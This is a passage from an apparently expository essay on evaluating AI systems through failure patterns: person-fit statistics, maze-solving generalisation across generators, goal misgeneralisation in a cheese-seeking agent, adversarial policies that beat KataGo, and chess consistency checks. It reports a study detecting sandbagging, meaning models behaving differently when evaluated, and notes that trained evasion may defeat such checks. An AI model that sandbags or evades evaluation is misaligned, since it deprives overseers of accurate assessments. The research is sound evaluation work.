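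The largest possible number of errors for r successes on n instances is r(n − r), reached when the system solves only the hardest ones. Here it is 6 × 4 = 24. *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* describes a standard index that divides the count by this maximum, which gives 11/24, or 0.46. The count of 11 is close to the 12 errors expected if the six successes fell on the mazes at random, so the difficulty ranking is almost useless for predicting which mazes the second system will solve.

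Counting pairs makes serious violations weigh more than trivial ones. A system that fails maze 6 but solves maze 7 (1111101000) has one error, which could easily occur because the two mazes are nearly equal in difficulty. A system that fails maze 1, the easiest, but solves mazes 2 through 7 (0111111000) has six errors.

Person-fit statistics extend this idea by asking how probable a whole pattern of results is for a test-taker of a given ability. One of the most popular, l_z, starts from the logistic model. If p is the probability of the observed pattern, then

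l_z = (ln p − E[ln p]) / SD[ln p],

where ln is the natural logarithm, E is the average over all the patterns that a test-taker of that ability might produce, and SD is the standard deviation. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is improbable.

Suppose the model predicts success rates of 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 50, 35, 20 and 15% on the ten mazes. These add up to six expected successes, which matches both systems' scores. The first system's pattern is then more than 200 times as probable as the second's. The l_z value is about 1.3 for the first system and about −2.1 for the second.

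If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, only about 2% of test-takers would score below −2.1. But the statistician Tom Snijders showed in 2001 that it does not when ability is estimated from the same answers, as *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains. There are also only ten instances, and researchers usually want at least 20 for this purpose.

Psychologists use such statistics to flag people who may have guessed or cheated. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* suggests that flagged people may also have taken a different approach to the questions. Psychologists usually treat a flagged result as untrustworthy, but Maddox and Zumbo (2026) argue that unexpected answers can also show how people engage with a test and how to improve it. Their advice suits AI evaluation, where a different approach to the questions is often the most likely explanation for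 unexpected answers.

### Person fit applied to AI systems

Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used Guttman errors to look for students who cheat with chatbots. They gave two multiple-choice tests, a 22-question chemistry test and a 20-question quantitative entrance exam, to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 times each. The chatbots' answers made up only 5% of the data, so the order of difficulty came almost entirely from the students' answers. On both tests, all three chatbots had significantly more Guttman errors than the students.

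The difference is probably real, but the significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 independent test-takers. Some questions also included figures, which chatbots at the time handled poorly. If the chatbots failed those questions, that cluster of failures could account for part of the result.

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues published a larger application, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted logistic models to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks to detect sandbagging, which here means that a model behaves differently because it is being evaluated. To create test cases, they told models that an evaluation was in progress and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either on every question, only in the category of harm where they were weakest, or only when a certain phrase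 appeared.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem with the normal distribution by comparing each l_z value with those of 171 ordinary models. They flagged any value below the tenth percentile, a threshold that would also flag about 10% of ordinary models. This caught 90% of the cases in which a model changed its behaviour in one category and 97% of those that depended on a phrase, but only 35% of the cases in which a model was cautious throughout.

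The gap arises because a model that becomes more cautious on every question can look like an ordinary model with a higher safety score, so its pattern of answers remains probable. A model that improves only where it was weakest passes hard questions while still failing easier ones elsewhere, which makes its pattern improbable. A model that fails a cluster of easy instances while passing harder ones should also produce an improbable pattern. A low l_z value could be a sign that something is wrong, but it would not identify the feature the failures share. All the sandbagging in the study came from prompts, so detection rates may be lower for models whose training helps them evade such checks.

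### Slips, steady decline and clusters

A score of 80% can come from three different patterns of failure. A system may fail at random, with the same chance of failing on every instance. It may fail steadily more often as difficulty rises. Or it may have a failure cluster. The table gives an invented example with 500 mazes, 100 at each of five levels of difficulty. The third system fails all 20 mazes with loops at each level and solves all the others.

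| | Random slips | Steady decline | Failure cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 80% | 98% | 80% |
| Level 2 | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Level 3 | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Level 4 | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 80% | 53% | 80% |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mazes failed on both of two attempts | 4% | 6.7% | 20% |

The characteristic curve distinguishes steady decline from the other two, but it cannot distinguish random slips from this failure cluster, because both curves are flat. Counting order violations in single attempts would not distinguish them either, because both would produce about the same number. If the looped mazes had all been at level 1, the curve would have dipped there. If they had all been at level 5, the cluster would have looked like ordinary difficulty, with few or no violations.

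Repeated attempts at the same mazes show whether failures are random slips or part of the cluster. A system that slips at random on 20% of attempts fails a given maze twice in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so it will fail about 20 of the 500 mazes both times. The system with the cluster fails the same 100 mazes every time.

This works because repeated attempts allow an evaluator to split the variance of the results, s(1 − s), into two parts:

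s(1 − s) = E[ψ(1 − ψ)] + Var(ψ),

where ψ is the system's expected success on one maze. The first part is variation between attempts at the same maze, and the second is variation between mazes. At a score of 80%, the total is 0.16. For the random slips it all comes from the first part, and for the cluster it all comes from the second.

Real systems usually have some of each. Two attempts per maze are enough to estimate the split, because the share of mazes that a system fails twice equals (1 − s)² + Var(ψ). If a system scores 80% and fails 12% of the mazes twice, Var(ψ) is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, so half of the total variance of 0.16 lies between mazes. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) criticises average accuracy for ignoring both the randomness of a model's outputs and the differences between questions.

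Mazes also differ in difficulty, which adds to the variation between them. In the invented example, steady decline alone gives a Var(ψ) of about 0.03. To set this aside, an evaluator can compare only mazes of the same difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo do this with a measure called generality,

γ = 1/(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_H²),

where σ_h² is the variance of a system's results across the instances at difficulty level h, and H is the highest level. If the evaluator knows ψ for every maze, the system with the cluster has a generality of 1/(5 × 0.16) = 1.25. The other two have infinite generality, since in this example each treats all mazes of the same difficulty alike. With only one attempt per maze, the system that slips at random would also get about 1.25.

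Repeated failure does not prove that a failure cluster exists. The mazes a system fails every time may have nothing in common, so someone has to look for a shared feature. The benchmark itself may also be at fault. Truong, Tu and colleagues point out that many benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and incorrect answer keys. An easy question with the wrong answer in the key will look like a repeated failure, especially for the best systems.

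Repeating a test does not help when a system always responds in the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per question with the models' deliberate randomness turned off, which is common practice because it makes results easier to reproduce. A consistent failure might then be due only to the question's wording. An evaluator can check for this by making changes that should not matter, such as giving a maze solver the mirror image of the same maze.

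### Whose difficulty?

All these methods need a ranking, and critics can object that people rank instances by what is hard for people. A machine may have a different order of difficulty, so an order violation may reflect a bad choice of difficulty measure rather than the machine's competence. Hernández-Orallo asks how anyone could call the letters "gabcdef" easier to sort than "gdaefcb" without first choosing a sorting method. The first string has only one letter out of place, which helps some methods and makes no difference to others.

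Evidence from language models gives this objection considerable support. Kordi and colleagues measured how difficult questions were for thousands of models, then compared the results with school grades, expert ratings, question length and other common measures. Most of these measures had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, but on the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro it was −0.28 for the same measure, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier.

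Yet machines do not seem to share one order of difficulty that could be used instead. *JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 112 language models on ten benchmarks. Models with higher overall accuracy regularly missed questions that weaker models answered correctly, even within a single benchmark. The logistic model predicted that almost all the language models would pass, or almost all would fail, on 42.5% of 3,000 questions, but they were unanimous on only 2.7%.

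If every system has its own order of difficulty, the objection risks becoming untestable, because an evaluator can always remove the violations afterwards by moving whatever the system failed to the hard end. A system's order explains something only if it predicts results on instances the system has not yet tried. The order for the program that follows one wall in the earlier example would pass this test, because anyone who knows that loops can trap the program can predict many of its failures in new mazes, including small mazes that people find trivial.

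Defenders of the human order of difficulty reply that users rely on it when they decide what to delegate. Users usually have to decide without knowing how a system works. In the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

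People also delegate easy instances more often than they think they will. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", and more than 21% used it to work out which day is two days after Monday. Almost nobody had said beforehand that they would use AI for either question. People probably check such answers less carefully than answers to questions they consider difficult, so a failure on an easy instance could do more damage than its share of the test suggests.

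The critics are right that violating the human order of difficulty does not prove a lack of competence. The wall-following program solves 98% of mazes without loops, and that figure is accurate even though the program fails elsewhere. Their argument is also stronger when users can learn the machine's order of difficulty, as they have with the pocket calculator, or when another program decides which instances to delegate.

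Those who defend ranking instances by human expectations are right about what someone can safely infer from a success. A person who watches the program solve ten large mazes will probably trust it with a small one that contains a loop, but has no good reason to. For that person, a ranking based on human expectations identifies the dangerous instances better than one based on how hard each instance is for the program.

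An evaluator can look for instances where the two rankings differ. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, takes a related approach with a method that educational researchers use to check tests for bias. The method compares groups with the same overall ability and picks out the questions on which one group still does better than the other.

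## Maze solving: one task, different results for different kinds of maze

Researchers who test maze solving usually make the mazes with a program called a maze generator. The generator determines how often long corridors, forks, dead ends and loops occur, so it sets the instance distribution. A claim that a system "solves mazes" is often based on tests using mazes from a single generator.

### How generators differ

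Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used five generators on the same 30-by-30 grid. Three of them make mazes without loops, so exactly one route connects any two open squares:

- Randomised depth-first search carves a passage in random directions until it gets stuck, then backs up until it finds a new direction and carves again. This makes long corridors with few forks.
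- Kruskal's algorithm starts with every cell walled in and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose removal would create a loop. It tends to make short connections and dead ends.
- Wilson's algorithm takes a random walk from an unused cell until it hits the existing maze, erases any loops in the trail and adds what is left. Every possible loop-free maze is equally likely.

The other two generators allow loops. The Drunkard's Walk starts from solid wall and digs out squares along a random walk, producing a cave-like maze with open chambers and looping corridors. The random-wall method turns between 30% and 50% of the squares into walls and discards any grid with no route or only a trivial one.

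The three loop-free generators lay out passages on a 15-by-15 lattice of cells. Connecting 225 cells without a loop takes exactly 224 openings, so every maze they make has 449 open squares out of 900. Depth-first and Wilson mazes therefore have the same grid size and the same share of walls, so these measures can't distinguish them.

Researchers can also add loops gradually. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) starts from a depth-first maze and removes each remaining wall with 10% probability. It also uses "forkless" mazes, in which no cell has more than two connections.

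### Which maze is harder?

Evaluators grade the difficulty of mazes in different ways. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) keeps the grid at 10 by 10 and grades mazes only by the length of the route, with up to 6 moves counted as easy, 7 to 17 as medium and 18 to 30 as hard. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) uses seven sizes, from 3 by 3 to 30 by 30, and grades mazes within each size by the number of decision points on the route, the density of dead ends, and the total length of the wrong branches relative to the right route. Valmeekam and colleagues count the operations that A-star, a standard search algorithm, needs to find a shortest route.

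A maze can be hard by one of these measures and easy by another. A large maze is trivial if the goal is next to the start. A maze without forks may have a long route with many turns, but the solver never has to choose between two ways forward. An empty 30-by-30 grid has no dead ends, yet crossing it from corner to corner takes 58 moves. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) points out that depth-first mazes have long paths but only one solution, while grids with random walls have many solutions, sometimes including several equally short ones.

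### Training on one generator and testing on five

Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of an A-star search through it, and the route. They trained one model only on Wilson mazes and another only on random-wall mazes. They then tested both on 1,000 mazes from each generator and accepted any valid route, even if it was not the shortest.

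| Training mazes | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% | 44.7% |

The two models would score nearly the same on a benchmark that mixed the five kinds of maze equally. The first model would score far higher than the second on a benchmark of only Wilson mazes, but zero on a benchmark of only caves.

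This failure cluster remains even when the model scores better on the familiar mazes. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers paired each Wilson maze with the search record of a different maze, then trained the model further by rewarding correct routes. The model reached 99.5% on Wilson mazes, 99.3% on Kruskal mazes and 81.9% on depth-first mazes, but only 14.4% on the Drunkard's Walk and 0.4% on random walls.

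The results don't prove that loops are responsible. Caves also have open chambers and irregular walls, and the experiment changed all of these together.

The failures look much more orderly within a single generator. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with search records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 72.8% of mazes with shorter records and 67.8% of new mazes in the training range, but only 35.0% of mazes with records of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% with records of 4,000 to 4,500. An evaluator who saw only these figures would conclude that the model does worse as mazes get harder and expect it to do well on very easy ones.

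Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested that expectation with 100 grids that had no walls. Their model, trained on Wilson mazes in the same way, had solved 80% of new Wilson mazes, but it solved only 5 of the 100 empty grids. On some of the easiest, it kept producing search steps until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. This is a very clear order violation, since people would hardly call an empty grid a maze. Palod and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how far a grid is from the training mazes, and an empty grid has twice as many open squares as any maze the model had trained on.

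### A network that solves huge mazes and fails small ones

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines two networks that earlier researchers had trained on 50,000 mazes measuring 9 by 9. Both networks can repeat the same calculation more times for larger mazes. The better one, DT-Net, solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99.

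All the training mazes had no loops and started in a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues let mazes start anywhere, DT-Net's success rate on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Some of those starting points were presumably still dead ends, where the network had no trouble, so its success rate on the others must have been below 72%. Accuracy fell with more openings beside the start, but it hardly changed with maze size.

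Adding loops also reduced accuracy sharply, and more computation did not help. Knutson and colleagues found that this is probably because DT-Net behaves like dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly blocks off any square with only one way out, apart from the start and the goal. This leaves only the route in a maze without loops, but the method can't remove a loop because a loop has no dead end. Across 143,000 mazes, DT-Net gave the same output as dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when that output was wrong.

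The idea that the networks solve mazes by filling in dead ends explains well why they fail on mazes with loops, and would let someone predict new failures. It does not explain why they fail some mazes when the starting point varies, because dead-end filling works wherever the route begins. Knutson and colleagues found no clear visible difference between those mazes and the ones the networks solved.

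Adding loops to the training mazes helped the networks handle loops. The researchers gave each leftover wall in those mazes a 1% chance of opening. A 9-by-9 maze has 16 such walls, so only about 15% of the mazes would contain a loop, yet DT-Net's overall accuracy jumped. But as the researchers added more loops, the networks got worse at solving mazes larger than those in training.

If an evaluator reported the largest maze that the original DT-Net reliably solves, as Burden suggests, the figure would be at least 99 by 99. That would mislead anyone who then gave DT-Net small mazes with loops, so the figure is useful only when reported with the conditions under which it holds.

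### Size, shape and input format

The language models that Jiang and colleagues tested failed more often on larger mazes. The strongest of the three, DeepSeek-V3, solved 96% of 3-by-3 mazes and 6% of 10-by-10 ones. Branching and dead ends made little difference. At 5 by 5, the three models together solved 30% to 32% of the mazes in each difficulty group. This is evidence against the idea that every system has strange clusters of failure. But none of the mazes had loops, and the models were already old by 2026. The start and goal were always in opposite corners, so larger mazes also had longer routes, and the experiment could not separate the effect of size from that of route length.

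In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) reported results separately for different kinds of maze. They gave a video generator, Wan2.2-14B, a picture of an elf on a grid with frozen lakes and asked it for a clip of the elf reaching a gift. They counted a maze as solved if at least one of two selected clips succeeded. On 8-by-8 grids, the success rate was 7.5% with the gift in the far corner and 62.2% with the gift in a random place. The far corner is at least 14 moves away, and success dropped below 10% at 13 moves. The share of the grid covered by lakes had almost no correlation with success.

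The limit seems to come mostly from clip length. When Newman and colleagues joined several clips, success on routes of 10 to 13 moves rose from 7% with ordinary sampling to 67%. They also found one weakness that does not fit this pattern, which was that the model had particular trouble with simple mazes in which the elf had to go around a lake instead of straight to the gift.

The shape of the maze can also affect the results. In *Thinking with Video* (2025), the video model Sora-2 solved 20 of 50 square mazes but none of 50 hexagonal and none of 50 circular ones. The pooled score would be 13%, which doesn't match the score for any of the three shapes. Without matched route lengths, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from shape alone.

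*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports one main maze score per model, which is 3.67% for both the video model Veo-3 and the image model Nano-banana. Veo-3 solved about 11% of the easy mazes and none of the medium or hard ones, a difference that the single score doesn't show. The algorithm used to generate the mazes made little difference, as Veo-3 scored 10.5% on easy depth-first mazes and 11.5% on easy Wilson mazes.

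Models can also score zero for different reasons. Sora-2 and Wan-2.2 both scored 0% in this study, but Sora-2 redrew the maze every time, while Wan-2.2 usually kept the maze and drew a path through its walls. GPT-image-1.5 altered at least 96% of the easy mazes and almost none of the hard ones, though it crossed walls in most mazes of both kinds. Sora-2 scored 40% on square mazes in *Thinking with Video*, and the difference from its 0% here may partly reflect the scoring. Cai and colleagues fail a video if the maze changes substantially in any frame, whereas *Thinking with Video* checks only the final frame.

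Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes to solve without tools. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 main mazes. It solved all 16 in the group that combined large grids, dense walls and traps, but only 13 of 15 in each of two plainer groups. This is weak evidence of an order violation, because four failures placed at random among those 46 mazes would all fall outside the hard group about one time in six. At a lower reasoning setting, the same model solved all 15 mazes in one of the plainer groups.

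GPT-5.5 did much worse on ten additional 20-by-20 mazes, solving four. For three of those four, the correct answer was that no route existed, so it solved only one of the seven mazes that had a route. Of the main 100 mazes, 28 also had no route. A program that always answered "no route" would therefore score 28%, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 31%.

Claude scored low mainly because it had trouble reading the pictures. When Rodríguez Salgado gave Opus 4.7 the same 100 mazes as text, it solved 90. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek-V3 solved 70% of small mazes given as lists of coordinates but only 5% given as pictures. Llama 3.3, however, scored 17% in both formats.

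Hiding the map also changes the problem. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), a language model learns about the maze only from the result of each move. None of the four models tested did better than a random walk on mazes of 5 by 4 or larger. Those mazes are tiny compared with the ones in the other studies, though stronger models might well do better.

### The cheese in the corner

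An older experiment produced a failure that no test on the training layout could have revealed. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger came up with the idea in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilt the experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first ran it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a video game in which a mouse looks for cheese in mazes made with Kruskal's algorithm.

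In the original game, the cheese could be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and trained agents by rewarding them for reaching the cheese. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agents ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

Suppose one system, π₁, always goes to the cheese and another, π₂, always goes to the corner. Whenever the cheese is in the corner, both take the mouse to the same square, so

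R(π₁, μ) = R(π₂, μ)

for every maze μ in the training distribution. A test that uses only such mazes will give both systems the same score, however many mazes it includes. Splitting the results by size, route length or number of dead ends would not help either. The evaluator has to move the cheese.

The agent's failures depend on where the cheese is, so it can fail easy mazes and solve harder ones. Cheese a few steps from the start is easy to reach, but an agent heading for the corner will miss it unless it is on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigates well but pursues the wrong goal. A low score alone would not distinguish such an agent from one that gets lost.

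More varied training reduced the problem. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear during training, the agents did better with cheese in random places, although location still influenced them until the region was quite large. In a related game, agents collect a coin that is normally at the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results.

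### When is a new kind of maze a new task?

For a model trained only on Wilson mazes, testing on depth-first mazes changes the instance distribution but not the task. Wilson's algorithm can produce every loop-free maze on its lattice, including every maze that depth-first search can make, so every depth-first layout was possible in training. A developer therefore can't blame the fall from 79.9% to 54.0% on a changed task, as they might for failures on caves.

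The objection is stronger for caves, because Wilson's algorithm can never produce them. It explains well why the model failed, but it does not settle whether the developer's claim was true, which depends on what the claim was meant to cover. The caves used the same grid, four moves and rule for a correct answer. If the developer said that the model finds routes through 30-by-30 grids, caves are instances of the task and the claim is false, but if the claim was only about loop-free mazes, the caves do not count against it.

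If the model had learned to search, it should solve the caves too, since A-star solves them without any change. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a network that had really learned an algorithm should generalise as the algorithm does.

Sometimes a new kind of maze also changes what counts as a correct answer. In a maze without loops, any route that never doubles back is the shortest one. In a maze with loops, such a route may not be the shortest. Knutson and colleagues accept only the shortest route, so one of their networks failed a maze by finding a valid route of length 11 when the shortest was 8. That route would have been correct if the task were only to get out of the maze.

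The training can even leave the correct answer undecided. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers meant the shape rather than the colour, and the training mazes didn't distinguish the two.

Knutson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say in general which changes in the test mazes are reasonable. The developer should at least state the scope of the claim before the test, because a developer who narrows it after every failure can never be proved wrong. For the Wilson-trained model, a defensible claim would be that it solves about 80% of Wilson mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, given as text. A buyer who needs routes through a warehouse, where the aisles form loops, could then see that the score doesn't cover mazes like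 theirs.

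## Chess and Go: beating champions and losing to weak players

In chess and Go, unlike in a maze task, an opponent can learn what a program handles badly and steer the game towards it. Evaluators can treat each opponent as an instance, as in Burden's scheme, to see which players the program loses to. They can also treat each position as an instance to see where in a game the program goes wrong.

The usual aggregate score is an Elo rating. Unlike an average over mazes, it predicts how any two players will do against each other, so individual results can contradict it.

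### What a rating predicts

The Elo formula gives a player's expected score in one game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If a player rated 2800 meets one rated 1600, the exponent is −1,200/400 = −3, so E = 1/1.001, or 0.999. The weaker player is expected to score about one point in a thousand games. The formula has the same form as the logistic model in item response theory, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty.

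Evaluators work backwards from results to ratings. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, ranked 39 language models on ten games, including chess. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ (gamma) and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B).

With R = 400 log₁₀ γ, this becomes the Elo formula. A's odds against B are γ_A/γ_B, and odds multiply along a chain of players:

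(γ_A/γ_B) × (γ_B/γ_C) = γ_A/γ_C.

If A beats B in three games out of four, A's odds are 3 to 1. If B does equally well against C, A's odds against C must be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, so A should win 90% of their games. More generally, if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. This property is called transitivity, and a single rating per player can't represent results that violate it.

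Suppose three programs play each other, with 100 games per pair. A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Every program wins 100 of its 200 games, so all three get the same rating. The rating formula then predicts an even contest for each pair, although one program in each pair always wins.

Plomecka and colleagues' ranking assumes that each model has a single transitive strength, which they list as a limitation. In the ranking's first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247.0 and 243.3. But Opus 5 won their matches in board games such as checkers, though not in chess, and Sol won at poker by 118 to 82.

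### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Go provides a real case close to Burden's hypothetical question about Deep Blue. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public.

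KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 search steps per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Their attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first attacker won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

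Training against the patched version produced a different attacker, and took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of games at one million steps and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points. At ten million steps, each move would take more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

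This attacker beats KataGo in 97.3% of games but loses to amateurs, and no set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A 97.3% win rate means odds of 36 to 1, which would place the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. If an amateur is 1,200 points below KataGo, KataGo's odds against the amateur are 1,000 to 1, and the attacker's odds should be 36,000 to 1. In fact, the amateur would probably win.

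This attacker beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. KataGo overestimates how safe the ring is, a mistake human players would avoid. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

Games with this strategy form a failure cluster. They also break the expected order of difficulty, because KataGo beats professionals but loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Misjudging one large ring is enough to lose a game, but such rings are so rare in ordinary games that the problem would barely affect an average over positions from those games.

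A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and learned to repeat the strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before play. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

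Other people have used ring strategies to beat several top programs, including FineArt and Leela Zero, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo. Without further training, the attacking program did much worse against other opponents, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An evaluator who relied on those two figures would have greatly underestimated what a person who understood the strategy could do.

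### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of the program's training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. These games made up 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself at first, and a few tenths of a percent later. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

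Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using a version from December 2023 that had received over twice as much of the special training. This version never lost to the original attacker, but an adapted attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on the old strategy. Adapting the attacker took 8% as much computation as the defence.

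More search still reduced the adapted attacker's win rate, from 65% at 4,096 steps to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the organisation FAR.AI. KataGo's developer added examples of the new attacks to the training games. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games at 65,536 steps against the May 2024 version.

They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from taking a stone back. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, already a superhuman setting, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

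The second defence was an arms race in which Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the defence stages, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker. With enough search, the final version lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had already faced. But the last attacker, which had trained against that final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps.

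The arms race did make KataGo harder to beat. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The surviving attacks still used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Humans can handle these variations about equally easily, but KataGo's training on one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to another.

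The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of its three games against professionals. An adapted attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

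This is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it evaluates incorrectly.

They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes fewer resources than finding it. The December 2023 version would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up of games against the original attacker, even though a slightly different opponent could beat it most of the time.

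### Go programs since then

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games by the KataGo attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.91% for this network and 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. However, recorded games are a fixed test, and the retrained KataGo had also done well against an attacker that could not adapt.

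Ju and colleagues studied the ladder, another pattern that spreads across the board. One player tries to capture a group of stones through a long zigzag of moves, and distant stones can decide the outcome. People find the idea fairly simple, but the convolutional network was right about only 59.15% of ladders in human games, and the mixed network about 80.01%.

KataGo's public training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The project's site, KataGo Distributed Training, describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient. It bases their ratings on more than two million games and uses a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". But the opponents are all KataGo networks, so the ratings reflect a weakness only if one of those networks exploits it. The site gives no results against ring strategies, and the vision transformer failed in 2024, so the switch may not have solved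 the problem.

A match in July 2026 showed how strong KataGo remains against conventional play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in each game. Some analysts had thought he might need six. Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory, but said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. By contrast, the expert on Wang's team had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won.

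### Positions that chess engines misjudge

Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. For chess, much of the evidence concerns single positions instead of whole games. An engine's evaluation of a position is hard to check when the engine is stronger than any human. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) therefore looked for contradictions. If an engine evaluates two positions differently when they must have the same value, at least one of its evaluations is wrong.

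They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than people, with four checks:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
- Recommended move: the evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.
- Mirroring: the evaluation should not change if White and Black swap positions.
- Rotation and reflection: turning or flipping the board should make no difference if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

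Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 corresponds to 25 percentage points in the expected score.

| Check | Positions tested | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
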